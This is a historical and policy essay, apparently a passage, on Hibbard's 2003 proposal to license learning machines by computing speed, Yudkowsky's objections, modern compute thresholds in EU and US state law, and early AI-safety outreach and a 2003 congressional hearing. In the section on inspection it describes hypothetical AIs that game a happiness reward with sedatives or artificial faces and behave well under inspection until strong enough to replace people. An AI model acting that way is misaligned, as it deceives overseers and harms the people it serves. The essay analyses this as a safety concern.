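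Hibbard also linked to a photograph of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that performed 4 × 10^13 operations a second. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in that sort of facility. The rule's threshold, N, was 25 times that speed, so, as he intended, the rule would not have affected the AI research of 2003.

### Inspectors, chips and informers

Hibbard called enforcement "a hard problem" but thought it would be necessary only until the Singularity, when safe AIs would take over the problem. He described a strict scheme and a looser one.

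Under the strict scheme, only the government could develop learning machines above the limit. The government's project would be modeled on the Manhattan Project, with contractors taking part and rival designs developed at the same time, as the "Fat Man" and "Little Boy" bombs were. It would have enough money to attract talented designers who might otherwise join an illegal project. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.

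To find outlaws, officials would look for their computers and their people. Although chips are everywhere, only a few factories make them. A plan called TCPA, already proposed, would have had manufacturers build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed that plan but borrowed its mechanism. Every chip above a certain speed would detect when it had been joined to a large cluster working on one closely connected problem, and would shut down unless it had an inspection certificate. He set the speed at N/1,000 or N/10,000, which is 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second.

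A government could also have been asked to ban open sales of chips above that speed and reserve them for certified, inspected server centres. Hibbard thought ordinary users would lose little. They need fast chips close at hand mainly for pictures and sound, and forecasters expected the chip technology of the day to stop improving at about 10^12.

The police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people, and people take bribes, quarrel and turn one another in. Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit and set up inspectorates modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

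The looser scheme kept the government project but also allowed licensed private ones. Inspectors would work inside the private design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied.

Hibbard openly acknowledged what could go wrong. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build machines that did 10^30 operations a second. Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, might reach human level with only 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of N and slow enough to escape his chip controls. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Each console would need to contribute only 10^9 operations a second for the total to reach N, and a chip that slow runs at a hundredth of the lower of Hibbard's two limits.

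### What an inspector would have seen

Yudkowsky replied that a machine with this reward might fill the world with tiny smiling mannequins. He also noted, in a passage Hibbard quoted, that a drug would satisfy the rule. The mannequin objection applies to inspection as much as to the rule, because the machine would behave well until it was strong enough to replace people. An inspector who sat with the design team for years would see a machine making people happy and would certify it.

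If a machine of this kind ran a hospital, its happiness detector would turn pictures from the ward cameras into a score. In the first year, the machine might raise the score by treating pain, the best method available to it. As its options changed, it might learn that sedatives worked better, and later that a row of artificial faces in front of the cameras worked best, even though its reward had stayed the same.

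Hibbard thought this confused intelligence with reflex. A baby loves its mother at first for touch, warmth and milk, he wrote, and as its mind develops it connects those simple values to a richer set about her. He enjoyed the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The analogy is appealing, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky. If the wife and the recording score the same, a better model of the world gives the machine no reason to choose the wife. Hibbard preferred her because he cared about more than the sound, and his rule gave the machine no other values at the start.

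He made a stronger point when he wrote that Yudkowsky's argument applies to any goal defined by something a machine can measure. The Institute had nothing better to put into a law, because its own supreme goal was vague. Nobody in 2003 could have written the half of the law that specified an AI's goals.

### Computing power without the values

Much of the draft is still usable without the clause about happiness. A law requiring a licence to run a learning machine above N doesn't depend on a theory of what an AI should value, and officials can enforce much of it by counting chips and visiting buildings. It would also have addressed a danger Yudkowsky raised in his first reply to Hibbard, that somebody might produce an AI by brute force on a very large computer.

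A campaigner in 2003 could have asked for a one-page bill requiring anyone who built a computer faster than 10^15 operations a second to register it and declare its purpose. Because the bill would have cost almost nothing and inconvenienced hardly anyone for years, Congress might have either passed it or ignored it, but members would at least have had a specific proposal to vote on.

It is less clear whether it would have improved the chances of a safe Singularity. With a register, the government would have known where the powerful machines were, but not what to do about them. With licences, somebody would have to decide who gets one, and the question of what the AI should value would have to be answered again. If researchers find more efficient methods, a dangerous machine may also fall below the limit. Hibbard's limit would have been most useful as a warning system and a way to gain time,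 but Yudkowsky thought that gaining time favoured careless builders.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a later writer repeated the challenge with a more ambitious aim, asking for a policy that would indefinitely halt research aimed at machines generally more capable than humanity. The writer ruled out chip export restrictions and inspections of large computer clusters as answers. That is reasonable for a ban, such as the one a 2026 bill proposes, because researchers can work out ideas on small machines. But Hibbard wanted the research to continue under supervision, which could sensibly begin with the large machines.

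### N on a single chip

The principle has held up better than the number. The chip maker NVIDIA advertises "one petaflop" for its older H100 processor in one of the number formats it supports. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, or N. NVIDIA lists its newer Rubin processor, now in full production, at 4 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers in training. One Rubin processor is thus 4 to 35 times as fast as the machines Hibbard wanted to regulate. Even its lowest listed speed is 4,000 times that of the chips he would have left on open sale at the more generous limit.

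The figures vary because processors calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers, which are good enough for AI training. With the 64-bit numbers that many scientific programs need, the same Rubin processor performs only 3.3 × 10^13 operations a second, slightly fewer than the Earth Simulator. Hibbard's draft didn't define "mathematical operation", and the processor is either far above N or far below it depending on the definition.

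A law that sets a numerical threshold also needs to give someone the power to change it. If Congress had passed the draft in 2003 and never amended it, anyone using one of these processors to train a program that sorts holiday photos might now need an exemption.

### Speed and total

Legislators now use much bigger numbers, usually 10^25 or 10^26, but these count the total operations a developer uses to train a model, however long the training takes. A machine running at exactly N would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 3,170 years.

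The table gives the same calculation for NVIDIA's equipment, at its full rated speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Machine | Operations a second | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's limit, N | 10^15 | 317 years | 3,170 years |
| One Rubin processor | 4 × 10^15 | 79 years | 792 years |
| A rack of 72 | 2.88 × 10^17 | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 17 hours | 7 days |

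Real training runs are slower than the rated speed. At a third of that speed, the large site would take about three weeks to reach 10^26 operations.

Hibbard imagined a machine that keeps learning as it works, as an animal does, so speed was a natural measure of how powerful its mind might be. Developers today do most of the training first and then run copies of the finished model. The model's abilities depend largely on the total amount of computation used to train it, and much less on whether the training took a month on many processors or a year on fewer. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act accordingly describes the cumulative computation used in training as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A limit on computing speed would restrict the faster project more than the slower one, even if both produced the same model. It would also cover machines that only run finished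 models.

Total operations are harder to police than speed. An inspector who walks through a building can estimate the speed of the machines inside, but needs the developer's records to learn how many operations went into a particular model. Hibbard's unit therefore suits an agency that controls chips, while the modern unit suits one that supervises companies.

The two are easy to confuse. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A developer would need 625,000 of the 100-megawatt sites in the table to reach that speed, so the rule would apply to nobody.

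### Thresholds in present law

The European Union has the lowest of the main thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below that figure, and it must revise the figure when technical progress requires it.

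California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. It also covers a developer who has started training and intends to pass the threshold. New York's definition is almost identical and takes effect in January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

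South Korea also uses 10^26, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The US International Trade Administration lists further South Korean criteria, such as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

These laws resemble the computing half of Hibbard's draft, but legislators could have arrived at the idea without reading it, since large computers are an obvious sign of a large AI project. The laws are also much milder than his strict scheme. None of them reserves large projects for the government, requires locks in chips, or prescribes what an AI must value. In California, a developer that crosses the threshold mainly has to publish information and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including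 the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

Hibbard expected the police to use bribes and feuds to recruit informers. California takes a gentler approach. It forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and it requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. Both approaches rely on people inside a project learning of the danger before officials do.

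The nearest thing to his inspectors comes from a law that the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits begin in 2028, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, would also require independent audits. An annual auditor hired by the developer still falls well short of a government inspector on the design team. Some laboratories promised in September 2026 to host outside evaluators, but no law requires them to keep that promise.

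Hibbard's worry about Novamente, that somebody might get the same intelligence from far less computing, also applies to modern thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that more efficient training, reinforcement learning and distillation undermine the European threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost.

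New York's legislators have already partly switched from regulating AI developers by computing power to regulating them by money. They now define "large" developers by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to check, and the test covers the wealthy organisations that Hibbard feared. But a start-up with $10 billion from investors and no revenue yet would escape the additional duties, however much computing power it had.

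The Illinois audits also mostly let developers decide what is required of them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. The legislature therefore doesn't have to choose a theory of AI safety, which avoids the problem Yudkowsky expected, that a legislature would enforce a bad one. But a company that promises thorough tests and skips some of them can fail its audit, while a more reckless competitor that promises very little can pass.

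## What did the activists do to be heard?

Hibbard posted his draft law to an email list where, by his account, most people opposed regulation. Few of the efforts to publicize the issue between 2000 and 2010 reached a much wider audience. The groups had little money and no political experience, and many of their members wanted the government to leave technology alone. They mostly addressed people who already liked computers and science fiction, usually in the hope of recruiting a donor or a programmer.

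### Donors before voters

Yudkowsky had decided whom to tell about superhuman AI, and in what order, before the Singularity Institute existed. When he wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he still wanted to bring it about quickly, so he worried that publicity would create opponents. He wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in the project and "no interference from politicians". He also hoped that television would ignore the subject and that people who feared technology would be preoccupied with something else.

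He did not expect this to last, because he thought the idea was too striking to stay in a small circle. He therefore planned to start with readers of publications like the technology site Slashdot and the science fiction magazine *Analog*, then win over Silicon Valley through magazines like *Wired*. The Institute would approach the general public only when it had to, or when it could handle a public fight. He thought that if the Singularity could arrive without becoming a matter of public policy, "maybe" it should.

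His reasons were partly practical. He estimated that finding one person who would help took at least 1,000 readers, or perhaps 100 if the readers already enjoyed such ideas. He wrote that charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. He also believed that a charity would lose its tax status if it lobbied, and that the Institute might need a separate organisation before anyone could talk to a member of Congress. American law actually allows charities a limited amount of lobbying.

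Yudkowsky matched the outreach to the money:

| Money available | What the Institute could do to spread its ideas |
|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | Leave it to volunteers and spend the money on about two programmers |
| About $10 million | Pay at least one "evangelist" and one or two writers, and hold conventions |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Campaign on a large scale, try to influence government hearings and set up a separate lobbying group |

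He later marked much of the plan obsolete, mainly because he had come to think a small private team could build the AI. This new view gave him even less reason to seek the public's help.

Under the plan's honesty rule, an introductory article could leave out the most startling ideas, as long as nobody who went on to read the rest would feel lied to. A writer might say that greater intelligence would help humanity without adding that it might rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. This is a reasonable way to introduce a difficult subject, but a reader who stopped after the introduction would have had no chance to object to what it left out.

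### A profile in *Wired*

The Institute first received press coverage in April 2001, after it released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wanted comments from AI researchers and hoped the accompanying guidelines would one day have the same standing as the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines. The day after the release, *Wired*'s news site ran a story about him, which cost the Institute nothing and probably reached far more people than the email lists did.

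*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) described Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old "self-proclaimed 'genius'" who had skipped high school and college. The article gave his SAT score and the age at which reading a Vernor Vinge novel led him to choose his life's work. It also reported that he had given his first allegiance to the Singularity instead of humanity, and that he would not be surprised if the next sunrise were the last. Yudkowsky's plan had assumed that newcomers would start with the milder web pages, but a reporter could read every page and quote the strangest.

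McCullagh also asked AI researchers what they thought. One, whom he did not name, called the work "worthless speculation" and asked to hear from Yudkowsky when he had a working program. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said more politely that making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) told McCullagh that the article had too much about Yudkowsky himself and too little about the idea. He would rather "turn grey and faceless" than let his life story get in the way. He thought even one technical point, such as that a Friendly AI would want to be friendly rather than merely obey a restriction, might have led a cognitive scientist to look further. He also thought it unfair to ask for code, since the Institute said openly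 that it had none and was begging for money to write some.

He was right about the missing idea, though the most damaging quotations were his own words. The demand for code was harder to deal with than he acknowledged, because a program good enough to impress AI researchers would have been a step towards the machine that worried him, and he had not yet finished a theory of how to make such a machine safe.

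People who knew Yudkowsky's work were also impatient. Leitl sided with the anonymous researcher and wrote that "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo." Adrian Tymes, another Extropian, urged Yudkowsky to publish his full design notes at once, because the people who could help might lose interest within days. Tymes guessed that using the publicity well could make the difference between a Friendly AI by 2010 and an unfriendly one after 2030, though he put the odds of this at a few percent at best. Meanwhile, SL4 members were debating how the Institute should handle the media. In June, Finney remarked that almost all press reports are inaccurate, and Yudkowsky replied that this matched his experience.

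That same month, *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) printed praise from Goertzel and from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer who chaired the Foresight Institute. Both already took part in these discussions. The paper still lacked the opinions Yudkowsky had wanted from university researchers.

### Letters, allies and advisory boards

Other transhumanists did try politics, but mostly to protect technology from its critics. In 2001 the Extropian Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, which was to unite groups against opponents of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. She counted Bill Joy and Greenpeace among the opponents. Hughes wrote the following March that there was no sign the project was more than a press release.

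The fight over cloning led to another appeal in August 2001, when Russell Blackford, an Australian on the Extropian list, urged transhumanists to become public intellectuals, novelists, artists and rock musicians, and above all to sound reasonable. He warned that the list's extreme politics would put off most intellectuals before the debate began.

In December 2002, during an argument about stem cells, Mark Walker of Toronto suggested a campaign of 10,000 letters. A hundred people would each write 34 letters over a year and send copies of each to a politician, a company and a journalist. Walker admitted that people on the list had discussed letter-writing before and had not followed through.

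A member who signed as Dan replied that politicians listen to their own constituents and to the heads of rich or powerful groups. A position paper from the National Rifle Association might change a politician's mind, he wrote, but one from a transhumanist group would not. He also advised the writers to hide that they were sending copies, so that the letters would not look like a campaign. His point about constituents mattered because a hundred writers spread over several countries could give most legislators no more than one or two letters from their own voters. Even if the letters had succeeded, they would have persuaded politicians to leave new technology alone, nearly the opposite of what Hibbard wanted.

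Hughes thought transhumanists should accept democratic government, including regulation. He argued that the public would accept new technologies more readily if officials checked that they were safe and made sure everybody could have them. Trade unions, for example, were less likely to resist automation when workers could count on retraining and a social safety net. He expected regulation to slow innovation at first and help it later. Hughes also saw that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because believers expected it to arrive without any collective action and so had no need to organise.

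Hughes was only partly an ally of Hibbard, because he wanted regulation so that people would accept human enhancement, while Hibbard wanted it to keep machines from harming people. But Hughes gave transhumanists a selfish reason to support regulation, which might have persuaded people who were not persuaded by warnings about machines.

The Lifeboat Foundation, which the American entrepreneur Eric Klien set up after the attacks of September 2001, focused on human survival. It proposed a separate "shield" against each of several dangers, including AI. It also invited scientists, writers and business people onto advisory boards, eventually recruiting hundreds. Members did not have to commit to a policy or a donation, so the size of the boards was little indication of how many people would act.

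### The film and the bulletin

The Institute came closest to addressing the general public in 2004. It had just hired Tyler Emerson as executive director, and in April it made Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for the previous two years, its advocacy director. Anissimov's job was to speak at conferences and explain the Institute's work to a wider audience. In the first issue of *The SIAI Voice*, an email bulletin planned for every other month, Emerson (2004) announced a website campaign called "3 Laws Unsafe".

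Emerson timed the campaign for the 16 July release of *I, Robot*, a film based on Asimov's stories. Asimov's laws required robots not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Many people thought rules like these were the obvious way to make a robot safe. Anyone who searched the web for the film might find the Institute's explanation of why such rules would fail.

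The idea was clever and cheap, because the film studio would pay to get the public interested. But in mid-May Emerson was still looking for people to design the site, write for it and get it ranked high in search results. He set no target for the number of readers, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the site had worked. He wanted readers to think critically about Asimov's laws, but he gave them nothing to ask of a politician. Readers who were convinced could send money or volunteer.

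The same bulletin shows how little money the Institute had. Nine donors had contributed in March and April. Two gave a total of $8,200, about 90% of the money, and the other seven gave $400 in single gifts and $280 a month. The Institute was also looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and had pledges of $2,000. Finding AI developers was "a top priority", and the team so far had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. One rich supporter could therefore help the Institute more than thousands of people who had enjoyed its website.

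### The Stanford summit

In 2006 the Institute got a much larger audience. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded a press release for an upcoming one-day meeting held by Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and the Institute. One of the press contacts was an outside publicity firm that dealt with business reporters and bloggers. The release advertised "a public discussion" with speakers including Bostrom, Drexler, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Cory Doctorow.

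Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quoted a blogger who counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The blogger had worked with Emerson on the event and so was not neutral. By Yudkowsky's old rule of thumb, about 18 of 1,800 people who already liked the subject would help. The most valuable helper, Peter Thiel, was already a speaker. According to a note from Emerson in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

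Three days before the meeting, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He had read the speakers' posted statements. Kurzweil supported regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but thought a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's precautions. Yudkowsky opposed regulation, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies. Bostrom might speak for regulation, but Hibbard knew of nothing he had written supporting it for AI.

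Hibbard called Hughes the obvious person to make the case and was puzzled that the organisers had left him out. He also suggested the Dalai Lama, as an ethical rather than a religious leader. When someone advised Hibbard to submit questions to the Summit instead, he sent two.

His complaint was fair. He asked only that the organisers give someone time to argue for regulation, whether or not they agreed with him. The programme had one speaker who wanted a ban and several who wanted few rules or none. If the speakers kept to their posted statements, the audience, including the reporters in the room, would not hear the case for allowing AI under supervision, which is roughly what the European Union and California later chose.

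The Summit became an annual event. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* describes a two-day conference with about 25 speakers, on subjects including AI, robotics and regenerative medicine. This breadth helped attract an audience, but a visitor could spend much of the weekend hearing about subjects other than the danger from AI.

### Respectable books

Scholars could tell people about the danger who would never attend such a conference. Bostrom tried this early, in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He complained that academics had written more about the dung fly than about human extinction, and thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He asked for more research and greater public awareness, so that politicians could usefully debate what to do. The paper took only his time to produce, and the term he introduced is still used. But it appeared in a journal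 founded by the World Transhumanist Association, so most of its first readers already knew the subject.

Two better-known authors followed. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of getting through the century without a severe setback in *Our Final Century* (2003). Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, recommended weighing the costs and benefits of preventing even very unlikely disasters in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). For instance, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing six billion people has an expected loss of 6,000 lives a year, so it would be worth spending a fair amount to prevent it.

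Both men had the reputation that Yudkowsky lacked, and neither came from the transhumanist groups. They discussed superintelligent machines but paid more attention to other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Their books made it more respectable to worry about catastrophe in general, but did less for the worry about AI. Posner's method is also hard to apply to a danger when estimates of its probability differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

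In 2008, Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's argument in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with a foreword by Rees. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared alongside chapters by specialists on volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. A cognitive scientist could read the argument without first learning about Yudkowsky's schooling, which is what he had wanted from *Wired* in 2001.

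### The experts' answer

In 2008 and 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers examined public fears about AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel. AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* describes its task as studying the "myths and potential realities" behind those fears and considering whether researchers needed guidelines or policies. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including David Waltz, who had once appealed for continued federal funding of AI, but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

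The panel talked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described the panel as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control over machines. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel's other groups discussed privacy, legal liability and malicious software that might learn about its victims.

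The chairs explained the lack of urgency by contrasting AI with biology in 1975, when biologists had recently learned to alter genes and had just paused some of their experiments. AI researchers described their own progress as somewhat disappointing. This was a good reason not to expect superhuman machines in 2010, but the interim report contained no answer to Good's argument about what would happen once machines could design better machines. Some panellists wanted more research just to define "intelligence explosion" properly, which suggests that they had not finished examining the idea that the panel doubted.

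The panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid unexpected outcomes. The Institute would have welcomed such work from AI researchers, even if they did it for other reasons.

Publicity about the Singularity had evidently reached the profession, since the panel's chairs noted growing interest among non-experts and mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the forthcoming film. Part of the profession's response was to propose reassuring people. Press coverage did little to help, as the *New York Times* headlined its story about the panel "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panel had a longer-lasting effect inside the field. Horvitz traced a later and far more ambitious project back to it in Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

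### Papers and benefactors

The Institute's supporters also began to question how it presented itself. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticised its public relations. In 2014 the post's author added that his concerns had been legitimate but that he had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the Institute.

By 2011 the Institute's staff were mainly trying to reach academics and potential colleagues. They described their work to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the notes Karnofsky (2011) published, the Institute spent roughly $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The Summit made a small profit. A fellows programme costing about $15,000 a month brought in interesting people for a few months at a time and had almost paid for itself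 in donations.

The staff said they wanted academic publications to improve the Institute's prestige and engage other intellectuals. They still listed "evangelism" among their activities, but its purpose was to interest people in the work and prepare for a team that would build a Friendly AI. Such a project might cost several million dollars a year. They did not mention persuading voters or legislators.

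In one sense this was a return to the plan of 1999, which had put donors and programmers first. The Institute's income was still in the first row of Yudkowsky's table, the range in which he had expected to leave outreach to volunteers. But the Institute was now after a different kind of researcher. In 2001 Yudkowsky had released a very long document and hoped academics would comment on it, whereas ten years later his colleagues were writing papers in the form academics were used to reading.

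Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could be an existential risk, but he doubted that the Institute could do much about it. He noted that famous people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the Institute's mission, and that the experts best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. He wanted to see impressive results, such as patents or useful software. The staff answered that publishing generally useful methods for building AI could be dangerous. Yudkowsky had been in much the same position in 2001, when researchers asked him for code.

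They had more success with rich technologists, some of whom later helped found AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas. He found no one and became a donor. Karnofsky thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, but he was not ready to endorse the Institute.

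## What happened when Congress discussed superhuman AI in 2003?

At a public hearing of the House Science Committee on 9 April 2003, Congressman Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked four witnesses when anyone would create an intelligence greater than any human's. Eight months later Congress passed a law that mentioned AI "which exceeds human capacity".

The hearing was about nanotechnology. The committee was considering H.R. 766, a bill to put federal nanotechnology research on a permanent footing, and wanted to hear how the technology was likely to affect society. The official transcript, the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), includes a background paper in which the staff told members about Joy's *Wired* essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about swarms of intelligent nanorobots that hunt people. The staff added that many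 experts thought Joy's predictions belonged in science fiction. Joy's warning therefore reached Congress as a story about tiny robots, because the committee was about to fund nanotechnology.

Kurzweil was the first witness. The others were Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a Rice University centre on nanotechnology and the environment; Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute. Nobody testified for the Singularity Institute.

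Most of the discussion concerned nearer-term dangers. Colvin wanted more research on what very small particles do inside the body. She said that self-replicating machines were not among the official goals of the national nanotechnology programme, and that most academic researchers in the field saw serious problems with the idea. Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens to judge new technologies before the public had to live with them. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, thought this would put sociology majors in charge of engineers and give a platform to the "nuts" who opposed modified crops in Europe. Kurzweil told him that open debate was different from regulation, and that he too worried about excessive regulation.

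### Sherman's five minutes

Sherman spoke next and spent nearly all of his five minutes on his own argument. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", more so than nuclear fusion, because intelligence had given people fusion. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was briefing other members on the Iraq war at the time, and Sherman answered Rohrabacher by describing the war as a technology control project, meant to stop the wrong people doing the wrong kinds of science. He implied that anyone who supported the war could hardly call controlling science foolish. He then imagined a Neanderthal looking at the first modern humans and asking, "Is that us?" He said people might soon have to ask the same about a new intelligence, without knowing whether it was their descendant or their competitor.

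By then he was out of time, so he asked each witness how many years "any of the branches of nanotechnology" would need to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human one. He advised them to pick a date too distant for anyone to hold them to it, since the members would forget the answers in less than a decade.

| Witness | Answer | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 26 years | 2029 |
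| Colvin | 45 years | 2048 |
| Winner | "I hope never" | None |
| Peterson | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

The witnesses may not all have been talking about machines. Sherman had counted genetic engineering and mixtures of living and non-living parts among the branches of nanotechnology, so a witness might have had an enhanced human in mind. Nobody explained their number, and nobody asked them to. Still, three of the four witnesses expected something more intelligent than any human within the lifetime of people then at school, and the fourth objected to the goal without calling it impossible. Peterson said she was surprised that the question had come up at the hearing at all.

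Winner also said that science and engineering at this scale were moving towards "a successor species to the human being", and predicted that the general public would be "profoundly distressed" when word got out. He wondered why taxpayers should pay for it.

Kurzweil replied that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, and that the technology would enhance the human species, not replace it. This is a reasonable description of implants, but it doesn't apply to a separate machine that thinks by itself, which Sherman's question also covered.

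The discussion ended there, with members talking about who could join the lunch Sherman had offered to buy the witnesses. The next speaker turned to modified crops. Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, later returned to Winner's remark, mainly because he thought such talk would scare people and might be misinformation. He asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers really had that goal. She sided with Kurzweil and said that the overtaking of human intelligence was too far off for anyone to study very accurately.

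Colvin had a point about method, because a laboratory could expose cells to small particles and measure what happened, but nobody in 2003 could run a comparable experiment on a superhuman machine. But she had just put such an intelligence 45 years away, and whether that was a long time depended on how long it would take to prepare. Hibbard expected the preparations to require a mass movement, a law, an agency and several treaties.

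Winner's forecast depended on word getting out, and the hearing did little to spread it. The next day Winner (2003) described the session on his blog, emphasising his proposal for citizens' panels and his doubts about whether nanotechnology deserved the money. He also copied out a *USA Today* report, but neither he nor the newspaper mentioned Sherman's question. An official summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), recorded the question in one short paragraph, which gave the range of answers as 25 to 45 years.

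### Five percent

Colvin proposed spending 5% of the nanotechnology budget on research into the technology's social, ethical and environmental effects. The Human Genome Project had set aside the same share. Sherman praised the idea at the hearing, and Kurzweil supported it in his closing remarks.

Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the committee and sponsored the bill, gave one of the best arguments for it. He told the witnesses that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, had invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology in 2001 but received few and funded none of them.

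The staff's background paper quoted the National Academy of Sciences on why this happened. A social scientist could compete with physicists and engineers for the same grants, before reviewers mostly looking for physics and engineering. Or she could join a bid for a large research centre, where studies of social effects were one of six optional activities. The NSF also required these bids to include some education or training, so nearly every team offered that, and very few offered social science. The committees that judged the bids had no social scientists on them. The Academy thought the NSF had acted in good faith but designed a process that produced nothing.

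The committee met on 1 May to amend the bill. Sherman and Bell proposed the 5% rule, and members argued over whether Congress should fix an amount at all, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). The proposal had some support, but the committee voted it down. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $118 million.

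Most of that money would have gone to questions like Colvin's. But spending even 1% of it on superhuman AI would have meant almost $400,000 a year, not far below the Singularity Institute's whole budget in 2011.

Opponents of a fixed share could have cited the NSF's experience. If few people sent in proposals, a compulsory $118 million might have gone to weak ones. That is a fair worry for the first year or two, but over time researchers tend to move towards subjects with reliable funding, and in 2001 nobody who studied the social effects of nanotechnology had reason to expect a grant.

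At the same meeting, the committee accepted another of Sherman's amendments, which clarified that research on social and ethical concerns included the implications of developing "nonhuman intelligence". Members who had just refused to set a funding amount could easily agree to this amendment because it assigned no money. Eight days later, Hibbard began his dispute with Yudkowsky on SL4.

Sherman told The Hill for *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) that one of humanity's last significant choices might be whether a carbon-based or a silicon-based being replaced it. Genetic engineers seemed to him a more immediate problem than computer scientists at that stage, because they started with living material that was already "self-aware and ambitious", and nobody knew whether a machine could be given those qualities. To illustrate his concern, he described a 900-pound creature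 with two brains and six feet and asked whether people would play soccer with it. The press enjoyed such remarks, but they probably didn't help him win votes for the 5%.

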